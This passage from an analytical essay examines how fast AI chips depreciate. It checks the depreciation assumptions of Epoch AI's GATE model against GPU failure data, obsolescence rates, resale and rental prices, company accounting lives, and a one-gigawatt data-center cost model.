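The change has little effect because growth in H depends on its distance from the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. H starts five orders of magnitude below the ceiling, and the shorter life increases that distance to about 5.5. GATE multiplies the growth rate of H by the share of the distance that remains. Once H has risen a hundredfold, that share is 60% with the original ceiling and 64% with the higher one. The two shares differ substantially only when H is near the ceiling. After a ten-thousandfold rise, they are 20% and 27%.

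Other uncertainties in the ceiling are larger. Epoch AI allows for two orders of magnitude in either direction. The published derivation also converts the energy limit from 4-bit to 16-bit precision, which lowers the limit by a factor of about 17, but then uses the unconverted number. Using the converted limit would lower the ceiling by 1.2 orders of magnitude, more than twice the effect of the shorter hardware life.

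### The default results and Epoch's reservations

With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, according to *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI blog post that introduced the model. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms invested about $200 billion in 2024. During the period of automation, economic growth in the model is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%.

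Epoch AI calls the immediate jump to 20% unrealistic and attributes such results to simplifications in the model, including the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. The default version also assumes that investors know for certain that AI will eventually automate all work. However, the model leaves out progress in non-AI technology, which would make growth even faster. According to the documentation, GATE's outputs are not Epoch AI's forecasts, its numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative patterns, and the optimization software can produce errors.

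The depreciation rate probably has little effect on the size of the initial jump. Suppose the compute stock starts at 10^28 operations per year, GATE's default for the compute available to run AI systems. Buying that much capacity new would cost only $10 billion at the initial value of H. If the planner spent the full $20 trillion a year on hardware, purchases would expand the stock at a rate of about 5.1 per year under the adjustment-cost formula. Lowering δ_Q from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise net growth only from 4.8 to 5.0. The depreciation rate matters more later, when the stock is larger and grows more slowly.

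Only full simulations could show how much more it matters, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published any with a different δ_Q. The paper gives permitted ranges for many parameters, including 0.3% to 20% for the depreciation of ordinary capital, but none for δ_Q. Epoch AI's earlier documentation described an online playground where readers could change the model's parameters, but did not specify whether δ_Q was one of them. The current documentation no longer directs readers to the playground. It lists the training compute needed for full automation, the point at which further automation begins, and the returns to hardware and software research as the most important parameters, and says that Epoch AI plans to release a sensitivity analysis.

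## How long AI chips last and hold their value

GATE's compute depreciation rate of 0.3 is a failure rate, so it can be tested directly against counts of broken chips. The rate r, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, describes lost value, so the relevant evidence is how much newer chips improve and what buyers pay for older ones. Company accounts provide evidence about the useful lives used in straight-line depreciation. Epoch AI's 2026 cost model of a data center also uses a fixed life.

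### How often recent chips fail

Most published failure rates count interrupted jobs rather than lost chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyzed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days and the smaller had 2.34, where a node is a server with eight GPUs. If every failure had destroyed one GPU, the clusters would have lost 30% and 11% of their GPUs a year, respectively.

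The 30% happens to equal GATE's depreciation rate, but many of these failures didn't involve a broken GPU. Network links and file systems were among the main causes, and at one point a driver bug was the largest. The failure rate on the larger cluster also varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days within a year, which would be strange if most failures came from chips wearing out.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 17% a year. This rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that only 220 of these came from GPUs or their memory, equivalent to about 9% a year, and that most memory errors clear after a restart.

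Replacement counts are much lower. Zeoli reports that Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, needed only four replacements among its 448 A100s over 895 days and two among its 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. Because the H100 figure is based on only two replacements, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than those in a training cluster. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, put average utilization at about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s.

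The same study shows that error counts can be misleading. Delta's A100s and A40s logged about 63,000 errors in two and a half years, but more than 60% were memory errors of one type, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. Servers were available 99.5% of the time.

Some operators report more failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those rates are for eight-GPU servers and each failure involved one GPU, 3% to 7.5% of GPUs would be affected each year. Repaired GPUs can be used again.

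GATE's 0.3 therefore looks too high as a rate of permanent failure, by a factor of at least three and perhaps more than thirty. After five years, 22% of chips would still work at a rate of 0.3, compared with 64% at 0.09 and 95% at 0.01. The same evidence supports Cottier and colleagues' decision to ignore failure.

These studies mostly cover chips in their first few years, so they can't rule out a rise in failures later. The evidence for older hardware is mainly companies' statements. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites Google's claim that eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilization and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, but Princeton CITP's opposing estimate of one to three years has a weaker basis. It relies partly on a quotation from an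 unnamed Google architect, which Goedecke traced to an anonymous investor's social media post, probably taken from a paid interview.

### How fast newer chips overtake older ones

Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the release of the last frontier model trained on it, based on five designs with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A frontier model here is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For seven earlier designs, the median was 2.6 years. Epoch AI excludes any design that trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it may still be used to train more. This probably biases the median downward, because it leaves out designs that are still training frontier models many years after release.

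AI chips can remain useful after developers stop using them for frontier training. A developer training one of the world's largest models wants the newest chips because older ones would need more servers, power and network connections for the same run. Smaller jobs do not have this problem. In Epoch AI's wider set of notable models, one chip design was still in use 6.5 years after its release. Older chips can also run finished models for users, because this work splits into many separate requests that the chips can share. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro, which argues that a larger number of older chips can often replace the latest ones in this work, and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

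The rate r fits this pattern better than a short fixed life does. Under r, a chip keeps 28% of its original value after 3.9 years, while three-year straight-line depreciation leaves it with none. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip's release.

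Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49% a year across all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The unadjusted figure, which is fairer to compare with resale prices, is 45% a year. At that rate, a chip whose value depended only on performance per dollar would lose 31% of its value a year, slightly more than the 28% under r.

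Progress was uneven, however. Performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. An H100 bought in early 2023 lost little value to obsolescence for about 18 months and a great deal soon after. An average rate such as r therefore overstates the cost of training runs in the slow period and understates it for runs just before or during a change of generation.

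### What buyers pay for older chips

Prices of new chips have fallen much more slowly than r implies. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the A100's price fell 17% between 2020 and 2022, or about 9% a year. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a drop of about 7% a year. If it had fallen at rate r, the 2025 price would have been $15,700. These figures don't include prices of used chips.

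Evidence on how well used chips hold their value conflicts. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its 2022 value and that the A100 has kept most of its original value. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The company is a reseller writing about its own market, and the A100 comes in several versions, which may explain part of the gap.

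Few large clusters reach the resale market. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that credit agreements at CoreWeave and two other cloud companies forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Operators also rarely move a rack once they have installed it. For most chips, the hourly rental price when the first contract ends is therefore better evidence of value than resale prices.

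Zeoli gives rental prices for both chips over time. The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in summer 2023, $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. The price fell further and then recovered, with the spot price at $2.75 in mid-September 2026. Amazon began renting out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58.

| Measure | Period | Average decline per year |
|---|---|---|
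| Value under r | any | 28% |
| New A100 price | 2020–2022 | 9% |
| New H100 price | 2023–2025 | 7% |
| Used H100 price, Blockworks | 2022–2026 | about 5% |
| Used A100 price, Standard Mobile Company | 2023–2026 | 23% to 43% |
| H100 rent | 2023–2026 | about 28% |
| A100 rent | 2020–2026 | about 18% |

The H100's rent has fallen at almost exactly the rate r, but this is partly luck, because the period begins at the height of a shortage. A chip's value also normally falls faster than its rent, because the value depends on all the rent the chip has yet to earn, minus running costs, and the chip has a finite life.

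### How scarcity supports the value of old chips

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. To a buyer who could get the GB200 at list price, an H100 was therefore worth at most 57% of its 2025 price, or about $14,800.

The limit rises when new chips are scarce. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports, citing the research firm Silicon Data, that Nvidia's B200, from the same generation as the GB200, resells at 158% of its original price. If buyers had to pay the same premium for the GB200, they could reasonably pay up to about $23,300 for an H100, or 90% of its 2025 price. That is close to the $24,000 implied by Blockworks' figure and a starting price of $30,000. Scarcity alone could explain why old chips have held their value so well, even if technical progress has not slowed.

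Charging a training run for the value its chips lose can understate the run's cost when chips gain value. For a B200 that gained 58%, the charge would be negative, even though the developer gave up substantial rent by using the chip instead of renting it out.

A shortage of electricity can lengthen or shorten the time a chip stays in use. Tom's Hardware lists power constraints and existing infrastructure among the reasons old GPUs stay profitable, since an owner who can't get more power for new chips may keep the old ones running. Princeton CITP argues that an owner with a fixed power supply will replace old chips because new ones earn more per kilowatt. Goedecke cites figures suggesting that Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work, or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt. Replacement then makes sense if new chips are available and the extra revenue covers their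 price.

Princeton CITP also doubted that the resale market could absorb so many old chips. In December 2025, when the H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and the A100 for $1.35, it argued that rents had fallen almost to operating cost. Zeoli estimates that cost at about $0.40 an hour for power and space, which leaves a much larger margin, and H100 rents have risen since. But CITP's concern about a glut is still reasonable, because rents fell by more than half in the two years after summer 2023 and could do so again if supply catches up with demand.

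### Useful lives in company accounts

The largest buyers depreciate their servers over five to six years. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, gives the lives in their latest annual reports:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, five for some | cut some from six to five in 2025 |
| Meta | five to 5.5 years | raised most to 5.5 in 2025 |
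| Alphabet | generally six years | none stated |
| Microsoft | two to six years | none stated |

These lives cover all servers, not just AI chips. On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's change reduced its net income by $1.0 billion that year, and Meta's added $2.59 billion. Amazon had already decided to retire some equipment early, which led to $920 million of accelerated depreciation in late 2024, according to Deep Quarry.

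The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips become obsolete in two to three years and that longer depreciation schedules inflate profits. Depreciating $1 billion of servers over three years instead of six raises the yearly expense from $167 million to $333 million. In November 2025, Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

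Alpine Macro's reply cites the software gains, the demand for running finished models, and China's demand for chips it cannot make itself. The continued rental of A100s is stronger evidence against Burry, because customers are paying well above running cost for six-year-old chips.

The analyst Azeem Azhar compared the industry's revenue with its depreciation. Blockworks reports that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while companies recorded $21 billion of depreciation. Azhar cautions that the margin is thin, that the figures exclude financing costs, and that supply could catch up with demand. Using this comparison against Burry is also a problem because the $21 billion depends on the depreciation schedules he disputes. If all of it came from servers with six-year lives, a five-year life would raise it to $25 billion and eliminate the surplus,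 and a three-year life would raise it to $42 billion.

Even if six years is a realistic life, straight-line depreciation may understate how much value a chip loses at first. Zeoli estimates how much an H100 earns after running costs if it is in use 70% of the time. The estimate assumes the chip was bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. The last column of the table below applies r from the date of purchase.

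| Year | Net cash earned | Six-year straight line | Exponential at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $5,800 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $4,200 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $3,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $2,200 |

The chip earns 64% of its six-year rental income in the first three years. Over the same period, using r allocates 62% of the purchase price, compared with 50% under straight-line depreciation. This supports using r to spread the cost, although the income figures for years four to six assume that rents stay at $2.35 an hour, and the 2023 shortage raised income in the first year.

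### The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier uses a fixed hardware life to model a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. That total is $8.5 billion a year.

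The model turns purchase prices into yearly costs with a capital recovery factor, the constant yearly payment that repays one dollar with interest over the life of the asset. For an interest rate i and a life of n years, it is

i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))

Epoch AI converts upfront costs to yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. The 0.24 factor could reflect a five-year life at 6.4% interest, 5.5 years at 9.3% or six years at 11.5%. Epoch AI also gives a total yearly cost of about $13 billion if the life is three years and $7 billion if it is seven. Those totals best fit a life of slightly over five years and interest of 8% to 9%.

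Recent loans suggest that this is realistic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease of Google TPUs to Anthropic. Most of the debt for the lease pays 5.75% interest, and the riskiest part pays 8.5%. Over five years, those rates give recovery factors of 0.236 and 0.254.

The published totals also imply that servers and networking cost roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion. With that split, applying the two factors and adding the operating costs gives $8.5 billion. The table shows the yearly total recalculated at 8% interest, first assuming that the hardware is worthless at the end of its life, as the recovery factor does, and then assuming that the owner can sell it for its value under r.

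| Life of servers and network | Recovery factor | Yearly total, no resale value | Yearly total, resale at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.388 | $12.0 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 4 years | 0.302 | $10.0 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 5 years | 0.250 | $8.7 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 6 years | 0.216 | $7.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

The three-year total without resale is about $1 billion below Epoch AI's figure, so this reconstruction may understate the cost of short hardware lives. Shortening the life from six years to three raises the yearly cost by 52% if the old hardware is worthless, but by 24% if the owner can sell it at r. A three-year replacement cycle is therefore very expensive only if nobody wants three-year-old chips, and in 2026 customers were still renting six-year-old A100s.
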